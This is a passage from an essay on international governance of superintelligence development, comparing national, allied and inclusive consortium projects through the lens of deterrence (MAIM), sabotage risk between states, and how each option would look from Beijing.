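Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a Manhattan Project for AI, but their argument relies more on threats than on trust. They think satellites could easily spot a huge desert compound, and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. Any state that tried to build superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to disable the project first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

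A rival could start by spying on the developers. It could then bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data, or hack the system so that the finished model performed poorly. If this failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would protect it from some of these attacks, but could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars and make construction take three to five times as long. The delay alone would use up any plausible lead.

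To keep the threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want better cyberweapons, so that governments don't need to use missiles.

Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this gives useful cover for a cyberattack. A hidden attack is less likely to start a war, but it is also less able to deter, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault has received no warning and has no reason to stop.

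Barnett and Scher doubt that the balance would last. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. This range is narrow, and a change in how developers train AI could eliminate it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better defences might rule out covert sabotage and most cyberattacks, leaving only the threat of missiles. In a crisis, each side would then have to guess whether the other meant that threat. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

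Even so, the possibility of sabotage weakens the case for speed. If a project announces that it intends to win, its rivals know they must act before it does. They also have easier options than bombing. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which would stop most new advanced chips from reaching American data centres.

### How would each model look from Beijing?

A national project would probably worry China most. One president could start a training run and decide to use the result, both in secret. Belfield ranks a national project below both private companies and an allied partnership on peacefulness and avoiding hostility, but first on security.

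Belfield thinks a club of allies would look less dangerous, because an American president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking. The members would also have to tell each other when a training run would start and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this information to China. This advantage is real but depends on the members' power. He expects the American government to make the main decisions and merely notify or consult its allies, who could complain or withdraw, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

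An exclusive consortium would also alarm China in a way that a purely American project would not. It could unite the countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to make them, and exclude China from both the chips and the models. Beijing might be less afraid of a surprise attack than it would be with an American project, but more afraid of being shut out permanently, which would give it a reason to spend even more on the programme in Shenzhen.

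Of the three models, only an inclusive consortium could give China benefits it would not want to lose. Under MacAskill's treaty, China could receive profits and access to some models even without joining. In the racing model, this lowers enmity, because an American success would no longer be entirely bad for China. But China would have to give up its own frontier training runs while its models are perhaps nine months behind, and leave decisions to a body in which the United States held most of the votes. It would be more likely to accept if it expected to fall further behind, but its leaders have a strong reason to wait as long as they believe they are catching up.
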